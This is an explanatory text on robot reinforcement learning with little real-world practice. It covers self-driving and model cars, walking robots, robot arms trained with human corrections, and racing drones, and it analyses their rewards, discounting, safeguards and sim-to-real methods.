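The car was rewarded for forward speed, which required no map or measurement of its position in the lane. Kendall and colleagues rejected a reward for staying near the middle of the lane because such a reward is only as good as its designer's intuition. Rewarding speed also gives the agent a reason to move, since standing still earns nothing. Knox and colleagues count Kendall and colleagues' paper among the four of the 19 they reviewed that did not use *reward shaping*, extra reward for behaviour thought to lead to success.

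Kendall and colleagues also write that the value of a state corresponds to the average distance the car travels before an infraction. That would be true without discounting, but they used a discount factor of 0.9. At ten steps a second, this gives the agent a horizon of about one second. The following calculation is not in their paper, but it uses only their figures. At 10 km/h, the car covers 0.28 metres per step, so its total discounted distance can never exceed 0.28 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.8 metres. The value of driving different distances at that speed is:

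| Distance before the driver takes over | Time | Discounted distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m | 1 s | 1.81 m |
| 10 m | 3.6 s | 2.72 m |
| 25 m | 9 s | 2.78 m |
| 250 m | 90 s | 2.78 m |

The last two rows differ by less than 0.01%, so this measure barely distinguishes a car that needs help after 25 metres from one that drives the whole road.

That probably did little harm in this experiment. A car that drifts towards the edge of a lane reaches it within a second or two, and an agent that always avoids a takeover in the next second will end up driving a long way. A discount factor of 0.9 had also worked best for lane following in simulation. Knox and colleagues treat discounting as part of the method for solving a task and judge reward functions by their undiscounted sums. On that view, Wayve's description of its goal is fair. But the agent learned to maximise the discounted sum, so that sum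 is a better guide to what it would do on a harder road.

A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 2.8 seconds to stop. With the same discount factor and step length, a takeover at the end of that time counts about 5% as much as an immediate one, so the agent would have little reason to start braking in time. A higher discount factor would help, but the agent would then have to learn from consequences that arrive much later.

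The reward also had no separate penalty for a takeover. When the driver took over, the episode ended and the agent lost only the reward it could have earned afterwards, at most 2.5 metres of discounted progress. The loss was the same whether the driver had corrected a harmless drift or prevented a collision.

### Learning from a driver's interventions

Because the agent learns from the safety driver's interventions, the driver's judgement becomes part of the task. A driver who waits until the last moment lets the agent practise recovering from mistakes, but also teaches it that driving near the edge is acceptable. In the simulator, Kendall and colleagues found that ending episodes early produced better policies.

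The driver's judgement affects the test results too. Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious driver who takes over often can prevent more collisions while making the system look worse on miles per disengagement, a common industry measure. The measure also doesn't account for how difficult the road was or what would have happened without the intervention. Wayve's measure, metres per intervention, has the same weaknesses, but these matter less when all the policies drive the same empty road.

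Kendall and colleagues acknowledge several problems with the reward. An agent trained to avoid interventions may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in the UK. They suggest making the reward depend on commands, so that the agent would have to turn right when told to. The reward also doesn't include a destination, so a car that drove round the same block all day could earn as much as one that took its passenger where they needed to go.

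They also expect the training signal to weaken as the agent improves. The car is rewarded for its speed at every step, but speed does not show whether it is steering well, so it learns that mostly from interventions. At 10 km/h, a policy that needs help every 7.35 metres produces an intervention every 2.6 seconds. A policy that needs help every 1,000 kilometres produces one every 20 hours, even at 50 km/h. The remaining failures may be the most serious, but the agent will have very few examples of them.

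### The same task with a $250 car

Few research groups can repeat an experiment that needs a full-sized car and a private road. *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Viitala, Boney and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a version for the Donkey car, a small open-source vehicle that costs about $250. The researchers added a larger battery and a tracking camera to measure the car's speed. The car had to complete three laps of a track about seven metres long and twice as wide as the car.

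In the basic task, the car moved at half a metre per second and the agent controlled only the steering. It received a reward of 1 for each twentieth of a second on the track and a penalty of 10 for leaving it. The penalty cancelled the reward from only half a second of driving, but Wayve's reward had no explicit penalty for failure. A program checked the camera image for the dark surface to detect when the car had left the track, and a person ended the episode if the program missed it.

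Viitala and colleagues tested two learning agents. One combined a variational autoencoder with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method similar to DDPG that also rewards the policy for acting somewhat randomly. The other, Dreamer, learned to predict what would happen next and practised on its predictions. They trained each agent five times on each of three tracks and reported the average and the variation. Dreamer learned to drive all three within five minutes of driving, while the SAC agent failed almost twice as many times before it learned. These repeated runs are stronger evidence of reliable learning than Wayve's best run, although the vehicle was easier to drive and went no faster than walking pace.

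The evidence is mixed on whether an agent needs compressed images. In the benchmark, SAC could not learn from raw pixels even in the Donkey car simulator, whereas Wayve's agent learned from them within ten episodes in Wayve's own simulator. The algorithms, networks and roads all differed, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

In another test, the agents also controlled their speed on the first track. The best SAC agent averaged 4.92 seconds a lap, compared with 5.79 for Dreamer, 5.82 for a person with a joystick and 6.62 for a network trained to imitate human driving. Dreamer's lead over the person is too small to mean much. The SAC agent's average lap time was about 15% shorter than the person's, but that was only one operator steering a toy-sized car by remote control.

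Viitala and colleagues also tested agents on tracks they had not trained on, which Wayve did not do with its car. The figures are average percentages of the maximum reward over five episodes, with SAC first and Dreamer second:

| Trained on | Tested on track 1 | Tested on track 2 | Tested on track 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Track 2 | 100 / 100 | 51 / 90 | 95 / 48 |
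| Track 3 | 22 / 99 | 22 / 25 | 100 / 100 |

Agents trained on track 1 could drive all three tracks. Track 3 had only sharp right-angle bends, and both agents trained there failed on track 2. Viitala and colleagues conclude that Dreamer generalises better than SAC, but its advantage comes mainly from training on track 3 and testing on track 1. Dreamer did much worse than SAC when trained on track 2 and tested on track 3. The agents trained on track 2 scored only 51% and 90% even on that track, and Viitala and colleagues note that the lighting had changed since training.

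## Small cars and robots that learned in about an hour or less

Wayve's car and the Donkey car only had to stay on a road at low speed. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a car to race and robots to walk, still with about an hour of practice or less. The racing car started from recordings of another robot. One walking robot needed only 20 minutes because its networks learned more from each step, and another practised on predictions from a model it had learned. In later projects with robot arms, a person corrected the robot during training. All these short practice times depended on some kind of help, and someone or something also had to deal with the crashes and falls.

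### A racing car that started from another robot's recordings

In *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) trained a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car to race around indoor and outdoor courses. The policy set the steering and throttle ten times a second, using the last three camera images, the car's motion, the previous action, and the direction and distance to the next checkpoint.

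Before the car drove, the team used offline reinforcement learning to train its vision on RECON, a set of recordings in which people drove a different robot slowly outdoors. A network learned to estimate how useful each recorded action was for reaching some goal. Half the goals were places the robot later visited, and the rest were random. The team then kept only the network's image encoder and stopped training it. RECON contains no fast driving, so the car still had to learn that from practice, but it started with an encoder suited to finding obstacles and free space. A fixed encoder also saves computing time, which matters when practice lasts only minutes.

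Next, a person drove one slow lap of each new course. The software took a few checkpoints from this lap (three or four on the indoor courses). Half of every training batch came from the slow lap and half from the car's own practice.

The reward at each step was

r = v · g / |g| − penalties

where v is the car's velocity and g is the vector to the next checkpoint. The first term is the speed at which the car approaches the checkpoint. At 3 metres per second, it is 3 if the car heads straight for the checkpoint, 1.5 if it is 60 degrees off, and negative if the car drives away. The penalties were for getting stuck and for hard sideways jolts, which usually meant a collision.

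Without discounting, this reward would barely favour speed. If the checkpoint is 15 metres straight ahead, a car going 3 metres per second gets there in 50 steps and earns 150, while a car going half as fast takes 100 steps and also earns 150. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Stachowicz and colleagues used, the totals are 118 and 95, and the faster car also starts earning on the next stretch sooner. A factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about ten seconds, compared with one second for Wayve's car. The longer horizon was probably necessary, because a checkpoint could be 40 metres away and out of sight, and the best route might first lead away from it.

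The lap times, in seconds, were:

| Course | Person's slow lap | Car's first lap | Car's best lap | Median of its last five | Expert driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor A | 54 | 114 | 32.7 | 39.0 | 25 |
| Indoor B | 70 | 225 | 44.2 | 65.7 | 43 |
| Indoor C | 17 | 117 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 7 |
| Outdoor D | 43 | 196 | 17.1 | 22.7 | 18 |
| Outdoor E | 160 | 282 | 62.1 | 94.0 | 40 |

Stachowicz and colleagues describe these lap times as within 5% of the expert's. That is true of the best laps on Indoor B and Outdoor D, but on the other three courses the best lap was about 30 to 55% slower than the expert's. The expert had the advantage of watching the car from outside. On Indoor C, a person who saw only the view from the car had a best lap of 11.1 seconds, slightly slower than the policy's. The headline figure of under 20 minutes is also a little generous, since they report 30 minutes for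 near-human performance on Indoor B and Outdoor D and up to 40 minutes for the full set of results.

The team removed each kind of help in turn on Indoor C to see how much it contributed. Without the RECON training, the best lap rose from 10.9 to 12.7 seconds. Without the slow lap in the training batches, it rose to 16.0 seconds. With an encoder trained on ordinary labelled photographs, the car completed its first lap in only 50 seconds, but its best lap was 19.7 seconds. A policy trained offline on 15 minutes of expert driving, with no practice of its own, never finished a lap. The published list has one run per variant, so some of the smaller differences may be luck, but the policy clearly needed practice on the course.

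Outdoors, the car learned to avoid tall grass because grass slowed it down, even though the reward had no term for grass. By the same logic, the reward gave it no reason to avoid anything that didn't slow or jolt it.

### More learning from every step

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, starting from random network weights and using no recordings of walking. Twenty times a second, the policy chose a target angle for each joint, and a conventional controller moved the legs. On a floor covered with foam tiles, the robot learned to walk in all four training runs. Each run took fewer than 20,000 control steps, which is about 17 minutes of data and 20 minutes of elapsed time.

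Smith and colleagues needed less data mainly because they used a high *update-to-data ratio*, the number of times the algorithm updates its critic for each step of experience. The usual ratio for this type of method is 1. They used 20, so their laptop made 20 critic updates and one actor update in the twentieth of a second between two actions. The first 1,000 steps were random, which left 19,000 steps for about 380,000 critic updates. Wayve's car had learned only between episodes, whereas Smith and colleagues updated after every step, which they found in simulation made learning faster and more stable.

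More updates can also make learning unstable. Suppose three leg movements are each worth 10, but the critic has few examples and estimates their values as 9, 10 and 12. The actor shifts towards the third movement, and the critic then uses the inflated 12 in its targets for earlier steps. Each update can spread the error further, so 20 updates per step can spread it far before the robot tries the movement and gets the data to correct it.

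*Regularisation* reduces this problem by restricting how closely a network can fit its training targets. Smith and colleagues compared several forms in simulation, averaging ten runs of each:

- SAC, the method from the Donkey car benchmark, needed about 30,000 steps to reach the target speed with a ratio of 20 and no extra regularisation.
- REDQ, which trains many critics and uses the lowest estimate from a random few, needed about 5,000 fewer. If a second critic values the third leg movement at 10, the lowest estimate is 10 and the error does not spread.
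- Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the estimate cannot depend on a few of them, did about as well as REDQ.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer to a standard average and spread, did best.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the critic needs suitable regularisation but that the exact choice matters less. On the real robot, they used a version with both dropout and layer normalisation because it takes much less computation than a large group of critics.

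The engineers also made the task easier by limiting how far each joint could move from a standard posture. Without this limit, the simulated robot made no progress. After early trials, they lowered the standing posture because the real robot fell less often that way.

The reward was highest when the robot walked forward at one to two times a target speed, with a small penalty for turning. In the first version, "forward" meant the direction the robot's body pointed. The robot learned to dive onto its head, because a robot falling nose first moves quickly in that direction. This reward misspecification was easy to spot because the behaviour looked nothing like walking. Smith and colleagues corrected the reward by measuring speed along the ground instead.

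The robot also learned to walk on a memory-foam mattress, deep bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail, in about 20 minutes each. On the mulch it learned to kick its front feet up to get clear of the bark. Because it trained separately on each surface, this is evidence that the method works on varied ground, but it doesn't show whether a policy that learned on foam could walk through mulch.

### Practising inside a learned model

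Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, used the same type of robot but trained its policy mainly on predictions. Their algorithm was Dreamer, which had also driven the Donkey car. Unlike PILCO, it can handle camera images. Several processes run at once:

1. The robot acts with its current policy and stores what happens in a replay buffer.
2. A *world model* trains on stored sequences. An auto-encoder compresses the sensor readings into a short code, a second network predicts the next code from the current one and the action, and a third predicts the reward.
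3. Starting from stored moments, the world model predicts 16 steps ahead while the policy chooses the actions. An actor and a critic learn from these imagined sequences.

Because the model predicts codes instead of whole images, a single graphics processor can work through about 16,000 imagined sequences at a time. The critic's target for each imagined step is

Vₜ = rₜ + γ [ (1 − λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λ Vₜ₊₁ ]

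Here v is the critic's estimate, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the target uses one predicted reward and then relies on the critic, as in ordinary Q-learning. If λ is 1, it uses all the predicted rewards and uses the critic only for what comes after the last step. Values in between limit the damage from errors in either the critic or the model. At 20 steps a second, 16 steps cover only 0.8 seconds, so the critic still has to estimate all later rewards.

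The robot started on its back. It could roll over after five minutes and stand after about 25, and within an hour it was hopping forward on all four legs. The reward had five parts: one for being upright, three for the posture of the legs and one for forward speed. Each part counted only while the earlier ones were at least 0.7, so the robot earned reward for progress long before it could walk.

Wu and colleagues also tried SAC, which learned to roll over but not to stand. Smith and colleagues used a version of SAC to teach a robot to walk in 20 minutes, but their robot started on its feet, had a ready-made policy for getting up and could move its joints only within narrow limits. Wu and colleagues' failure involved one version of SAC on a harder task, so it can't be generalized to all model-free learning. Their quadruped results also come from a single training run. On a small wheeled robot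 that had to roll to a fixed spot, a model-free method did about as well as Dreamer after two hours.

Two robot arms took longer, eight and ten hours. One had to move balls between bins. It received a reward of 1 for picking up a ball, −1 for dropping it in the same bin and 10 for dropping it in the other. Two model-free methods learned to pick up a ball and drop it straight back into the same bin. Dreamer learned to move 2.5 balls a minute, close to the speed of a person using a joystick. Its world model still made mistakes. In one imagined sequence, an orange ball turned green.

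The second arm stood near large windows, and Wu and colleagues trained it after sunset to keep the lighting constant. When the sun rose, strong light fell across the camera image and performance collapsed. The bins, the object and the reward had not changed, so this was distribution shift. Because the arm was still learning, it recovered after about five more hours of practice. The quadruped also adapted when the team began knocking it over with a pole. Within ten more minutes of training, it could withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones.

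### Learning with a person at the controls

A robot arm that explores at random will almost never fit a block into a hole, so it gets hardly any reward to learn from. SERL (Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) deals with this by combining human demonstrations with the robot's own practice. In HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues published in 2025, a person also watches every attempt and takes control when it goes wrong.

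The corrections strongly influence what the robot learns. The robot's own steps go into one store. Steps under human control go into both that store and a second one, which also holds the demonstrations. Each training batch takes half its data from each store. With 10,000 steps in the first store and 1,000 in the second, a step under human control appears in training 11 times as often as one of the robot's own.

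HIL-SERL takes a lot of human work. In *E2HiL*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran it on six tasks, including folding a towel and wiping a whiteboard. It succeeded in 66.7% of attempts on average, compared with 21.7% for a policy that only copied demonstrations. But a person controlled 59.4% of the training steps, or about 36 minutes of each hour of robot time.

Deng and colleagues improved on this by leaving some data out of the policy updates. They estimated how much each stored step would change the randomness of the policy. Steps with a very large effect can make the policy settle on one way of acting too early, and steps with almost no effect slow learning. Removing both kinds raised the success rate to 84.2% and cut the human share to 50.0%. Most of the removed steps came from human corrections, so a good part of the data that took the most human effort had been useless or harmful.

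Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample*, combined human correction with a world model. Their system takes an attempt by the real arm, changes its movements slightly and generates a video of what would probably have happened. A separate model then judges whether the generated attempt succeeded. Starting from 20 demonstrations per task, they compared this with HIL-SERL:

| Task | HIL-SERL | WorldSample |
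|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster's button | 84% after 30 min | 95% after 24 min |
| Insert a block in a hole | 63% after 60 min | 95% after 30 min |
| Pick out one object from several | 66% after 75 min | 95% after 50 min |
| Put an object in a container | 55% after 110 min | 84% after 100 min |
| Move a ring to another peg | 10% after 140 min | 42% after 120 min |

The paper's main reported result is a 59% reduction in average training steps, from 56,000 to 23,000, but physical interaction time fell by only 23%, from 83 to 64 minutes. On the two hardest tasks, the time saved was small, and the main benefit was a higher success rate.

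Generated data can also do harm if the system uses it carelessly. WorldSample limits it to 30% of a batch and uses less of it while the policy is still uncertain. Without this schedule, success at inserting the block fell from 95% to 61%, slightly below HIL-SERL's 63%. The critic had presumably learned from errors in the generated videos, a form of model bias.

The same laboratory at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore ran both comparisons, each time to test its own improvement. Its HIL-SERL figures are therefore baselines measured on its own robots and tasks, and the method may do better when its developers run it.

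Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, went further by using no real-world practice during reinforcement learning. Their policy predicts a video of the finished task and the movements to achieve it. A second, fixed model predicts what those movements would actually do. The reward is higher when the two predictions agree and when the final frame resembles a picture of the goal. Over four tasks on a real robot arm, this raised the average success rate from 43.4% to 75.1%. But people had first recorded 40 to 200 demonstrations for each task, and both models came from earlier, much larger training runs.

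### Crashes, falls and resets

FastRLAP's car collided often while it learned. On the three indoor courses, its detector counted 82 collisions in about 33 laps, 135 in about 18, and 126 in about 46. After a collision, or if the car had moved less than half a metre in three seconds, a script reversed it a short distance at a random steering angle. Practice then continued without human help. In a simulated test without the script, the first lap took 405 seconds instead of 174. The policy could only drive forwards, so it could not have freed the real car by itself.

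This worked because crashes did little harm. The car could reach almost 30 metres per second, but the team limited it to 3.5 indoors and 4.5 outdoors, and at those speeds a collision delayed the small model car by only a few seconds. A similar number of collisions would be unacceptable in a full-sized car. The team could not simply have prevented the collisions, because a collision penalty affects the policy only after the car has hit something.

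Collisions became rarer with practice but did not stop. On Indoor A, the last five laps had a median of zero collisions but a mean of two, so all ten collisions happened in one or two laps. Stachowicz and colleagues note that their system treats collisions only as a cause of task failure and does not slow down in unfamiliar surroundings. They expect larger vehicles to need that kind of caution.

Smith and colleagues' robot wore a protective shell. If it tilted by more than 30 degrees, the episode ended and a separate policy stood it up again. That policy came from an earlier project that had used about a million steps of simulated experience. When the robot neared the edge of its area, a person lifted it back, and it received no reward until its feet touched the ground. Wu and colleagues' robot learned to get up on its own, but a person still had to move it when it ran out of room. Wu and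 colleagues also filtered out rapid changes in the motor commands to protect the motors.

A humanoid that learned to score goals needed more human attention. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) trained it from demonstrations and 30 minutes of practice. The ball often left the camera's view, so they gave the policy a learned memory that predicted where the ball had gone. The robot scored in every test with this memory and in none without it. An episode ended whenever the robot fell, left the field or lost sight of the ball for too long. An operator then put the robot and the ball back by hand, and the system recorded no data during these resets. A safety filter also blocked movements towards the edge of the field, so the policy had less experience there and may depend on the filter after training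 too.

All of these safeguards affect what the agent learns. A padded floor or a closed course lets it experience failures that would otherwise be too damaging. A person who takes over in time prevents the worst failures, so the agent gets little or no data about them. Removing the fence or the person after training therefore changes the conditions the policy works in, even if the policy stays the same.

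### What else the short practice times relied on

The data accounts of these systems are very different:

| System | Real interaction | Demonstrations | Simulated or imagined experience | Earlier datasets and models | Human resets and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastRLAP racing car | Under 20 to 40 min per course | One slow lap, 17–160 s | None | Recordings of another robot | Speed limits and a recovery script |
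| Quadruped without a world model | 17 min of data | None | Simulator runs to choose the settings | A policy for standing up | Lifting the robot back into its area |
| Quadruped with a world model | 1 hour | None | Predictions of its own model | None | Moving the robot back into its area |
| Humanoid footballer | 30 min | Half of each training batch | A simulator study of the same method | Existing vision and walking software | A reset after every episode |
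| WorldSample arm | 24–120 min per task | 20 per task | Generated videos | A video model trained on a large collection | Corrections during attempts |
| Arm trained in a fixed world model | None after the demonstrations | 40–200 per task | All of its reinforcement learning | Two large pretrained models | A goal picture for each task |

The quadruped with a world model had the least outside help and needed more practice than the quadruped without one. The arm that did not practice in the real world used the most demonstrations, along with two large pretrained models.

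*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems such as HIL-SERL have reported their best results when the starting positions of objects varied by only a few centimetres. A few attempts are enough to cover a range that small. In the paper's simulations, HIL-SERL ended at 94% success when the starting positions were close together and at 2% when they were spread out. RLPD, the learning method behind HIL-SERL, fell from 84% to 0%. A high success rate after an hour of training may therefore apply only to a narrow range of starting positions.

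An average success rate can also hide where a policy fails. One of Ankile and colleagues' policies succeeded 86% of the time, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. If all positions were equally likely, it failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and less than 1% of the time elsewhere. A test that used only the easier positions would have made it look almost perfect.

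Their solution is to choose where practice starts. After each round of tests, the operator puts the objects back where the policy has just failed, and uses the remaining attempts for positions far from any tried so far. If the policy has made a serious mistake, such as dropping an object, the operator first corrects it so that the robot learns to pick the object up again. The operator then demonstrates the whole task from the same starting position so that the robot learns not to drop the object.

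On three real tasks, this approach, combined with a critic that chose among the policy's proposed actions, raised success by 10 to 34 percentage points over a standard method that learns only by imitating people. It also used far more human effort than WorldSample, which needed 20 demonstrations. Each real task began with 100 demonstrations, and every later round added 50 or 100 supervised attempts. During data collection, 98% of attempts were completed, including those the operator rescued. Ankile and colleagues tested the policies separately in 2,550 attempts from starting positions not used in training.

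## A racing drone trained in simulation and corrected with brief real flights

FastRLAP's small car could tolerate frequent collisions during practice, but a racing drone can exceed 100 km/h, and a crash at that speed can destroy it. Researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel therefore trained Swift, an autonomous drone, almost entirely in a simulator. They then used about 50 seconds of real flight to correct the simulator's remaining errors, as described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023). In June 2022, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots.

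### The gap between simulation and reality

Every simulator differs slightly from the machine it imitates, and researchers call this difference the *reality gap*. The simulated propellers may produce too much lift, or the simulated sensors may be too accurate. A policy trained in the simulator can suffer from model bias, just like one trained on a learned model, and may fail on the real machine. The reality gap is a kind of distribution shift that designers can expect before the machine moves, and they have two main remedies for it.

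One remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's properties during training so that the policy has to work on many slightly different machines. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied the physics while training a robot arm to push an object. The policy was never trained on the real arm but performed about as well there as in simulation. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) applied the idea to images by varying the lighting, viewpoint, background and look of the gates. The other remedy is to measure how the real machine differs from the simulator and correct the simulator to match.

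Suppose a car has to turn 20 degrees to get round a corner and hits the inside kerb if it turns more than 21 degrees. Its *steering gain* is the number of degrees it turns in one step per unit of steering command. In a simulator where the gain is always 1, the policy learns to command 20. The real car's gain is 10% higher, so the same command turns it 22 degrees and it hits the kerb.

Now suppose the simulator picks a new gain between 0.9 and 1.1 for every episode. If hitting the kerb costs far more than losing a step, the policy has to stay within 21 degrees even at the highest gain. Its command can't exceed 21 / 1.1 = 19.1, so it commands about 19 and makes up any shortfall at the next step. The table compares four ways of choosing the command:

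| Gain used in training | Command | Turn if the gain is 1.0 | Turn if it is 1.1 | Turn if it is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.0 | 20 | 20° | 22° (hits kerb) | 24° (hits kerb) |
| Random, 0.9 to 1.1 | 19 | 19° | 20.9° | 22.8° (hits kerb) |
| Random, 0.7 to 1.3 | 16 | 16° | 17.6° | 19.2° |
| Measured as 1.1 | 18.2 | 18.2° | 20° | 21.8° (hits kerb) |

Randomisation protects the car only against gains within the chosen range. A wide range is safer, but it makes the car turn too little at its actual gain of 1.1 and lose time at every corner. Measuring the gain lets the car turn exactly the right amount, but it will hit the kerb if the gain later rises to 1.2, perhaps because of new tyres. A policy with a memory could estimate the gain by comparing its first command with the turn that followed.

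### How Swift learned

Swift's perception system used a camera and motion sensors to track the drone's movement. It also located the drone by detecting the corners of the gates and comparing them with a map of the track. The policy was a small network with two layers of 128 units. It received 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for its previous action. It output a total thrust and three rates of rotation, the same commands a human pilot gives.

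Kaufmann and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. They ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy.
2. They flew the policy on the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. A motion-capture system, which follows markers on the drone with cameras around the hall, supplied its true position. The drone's own sensors recorded their estimates at the same time.
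3. They fitted one model to the errors in those estimates and another to the errors in the simulator's predicted accelerations.
4. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

In the races, the drone relied on its own sensors and computer.

The two kinds of error needed different models. Perception errors were partly random, so the team used Gaussian processes, the type of model PILCO had used to predict a machine's motion. The team drew new errors from these models for the simulated flights, so the policy practised with many plausible versions of the same drift. The errors in the physics were much more regular, so the simulator corrected each predicted acceleration using the five most similar moments in the flight data. If the real drone had accelerated upwards by 2 metres per second squared less than predicted in those moments, the simulator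 subtracted 2 from its prediction.

A second round of flights and retraining changed the simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round seems to have been enough for this track. But the 50 seconds are only part of the real data, because Kaufmann and colleagues had already used other flights on the same track to fit the simulator's model of air resistance and similar forces. Their measurements also required expensive equipment. IEEE Spectrum's *Superhuman Speed* describes a system of 36 infrared cameras that located a drone to within millimetres, 400 times a second.

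The reward at each step was

r = r_prog + r_perc + r_cmd − r_crash

The terms were:

- r_prog, the distance the drone had gained towards the centre of the next gate
- r_perc, a bonus for pointing the camera at the next gate
- r_cmd, which favoured smooth commands
- r_crash, a penalty of 5 for hitting a gate or leaving the permitted area, which also ended the episode

The camera bonus is an example of reward shaping. It rewards the drone for looking at a gate, which makes the position estimate more accurate but does not itself win a race. The reward did not depend on an opponent, and none of the policy's 31 inputs gave an opponent's position.

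To test the corrections, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with three other methods, including a policy trained with randomised physics and observations. All of them could fly the track under ideal conditions. With more realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, Swift still completed the track with slightly slower laps, but none of the other methods finished a lap. The comparison favoured Swift because the sensor errors came from the same model it had trained on. The other methods got further when they were also given this model, but only Swift completed the track reliably. These results are good evidence for measuring a simulator's errors, but weaker evidence against randomisation, since they may depend on the ranges the designers chose.

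### The races against champions

The track was 75 metres long with seven square gates, and a race lasted three laps. The pilots had a week to practise on it, and their drones had the same weight, shape and motors as Swift's. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper.

If Swift and the pilots had been equally good, Swift would still have won at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five. The times are stronger evidence that Swift was better. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human race, and over several hundred laps its times were lower on average and varied less.

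Some of that advantage came from the equipment. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

### Crashes, lighting and unfamiliar tracks

Eight of Swift's ten losses came after crashes, four into a gate and four into its opponent, which it had no way of taking into account. It lost the other two because it was slower than the pilot. The team had also chosen to fly close to the limit, and Kaufmann told IEEE Spectrum that they raised the speed after every successful run until the drone crashed. A slower version might have crashed less but would have lost some of its lead in lap time.

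Human pilots with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of a crash. Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, so it could take too much risk when ahead and too little when behind.

The pilots were also much better at recovering from crashes. They could hit something at full speed and still finish the race if the drone worked. Swift had no training in recovery because every simulated crash ended the episode.

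Changes in lighting were another weakness, because Swift's perception system depended on the track looking the way it had in training. NEDO, a Japanese research agency, says Swift could not handle conditions such as an overly bright room, and notes that the human pilots were more adaptable. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training the gate detector and the error model in more varied conditions.

Kaufmann and colleagues raced Swift only on the track it had trained for, and the corrections to its simulator came from flights there. The pilots had also practised on this track, so the races don't show who would have won on an unfamiliar one. A pilot could attempt a new track immediately, but Swift would need a new map and probably more training and new measurements, since the errors in its perception and in the simulator's physics depended partly on the track.

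### Learned drone racing in 2025 and 2026

*One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) compared policies trained with different amounts of randomisation by flying them on real drones. Policies trained without randomisation failed to transfer from the simulator. As the randomisation range increased from 10% to 30%, the policies became more robust but slower, as in the steering example. A single randomised policy could fly two substantially different drones, although slightly slower than policies trained for each one.

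In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology used randomisation to win a competition in Abu Dhabi. The organisers banned external tracking, so the team could not have measured its drone's errors there as Kaufmann and colleagues had. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team combined measurement with randomisation by estimating the drone's physical properties from flight data and then randomising them. For the fastest policy, the ranges were between 15% and 50% either side of the estimates.

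MonoRace used a single camera and reached 28.23 metres per second. It flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds and beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament, where their best recorded time was 19.71 seconds. However, the official results list no finishing time for the human in any of the three races against MonoRace, or for MonoRace itself in the final, so staying in the air evidently mattered as much as speed.

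The Delft simulator predicted completion times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not model errors in the camera-based position estimates. In simulation, all the team's policies succeeded about 90% of the time. The policy that won the time trial crashed in two of its seven real flights. Hard manoeuvres had pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and the faulty readings corrupted the drone's estimate of its own motion. The team then replaced such readings with predictions from its physics model, and all three flights with this change succeeded. The most reliable policy completed 88% of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds for the two laps.

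Bahnam and colleagues also corrected a misspecified reward. An early policy switched the motors almost constantly between minimum and maximum power, which made them overheat, and the reward did not penalize this. The team added a penalty for large changes in the motor commands.

Recovery was still a problem in January 2026, when the pilot MinChan Kim met an autonomous drone from TII Racing in the final of the next Abu Dhabi championship. TII Racing had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Kim and the drone were tied at four races each before the decider, according to Khaleej Times' Arabic report, *With Human Intelligence and Determination, MinChan Kim Defeats Autonomous Drones in Abu Dhabi*. The drone then hit a gate and could not recover. A researcher on its team said that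 Kim could continue after a crash but their drone could not, and that unfamiliar lighting could still affect its camera.

These drones also still depend on specific tracks. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that MonoRace had no preloaded map, but Bahnam and colleagues describe comparing its camera images with a map of the gates. According to *SkyDreamer* (2025), MonoRace's performance depended partly on an accurate map, rectangular gates of known size and precise camera calibration.

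Races between several drones are harder still. MonoRace could not detect other drones and flew into one in a four-drone race. Khaleej Times reports that in a similar race in 2026, two drones hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course, and only one finished.

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by including opponents in training. Their policy trained for 200 million steps against earlier versions of itself, a form of *self-play*, and against a fixed set of 20 other policies, some of which ignored their opponents. Its inputs included the relative position and velocity of every other drone.

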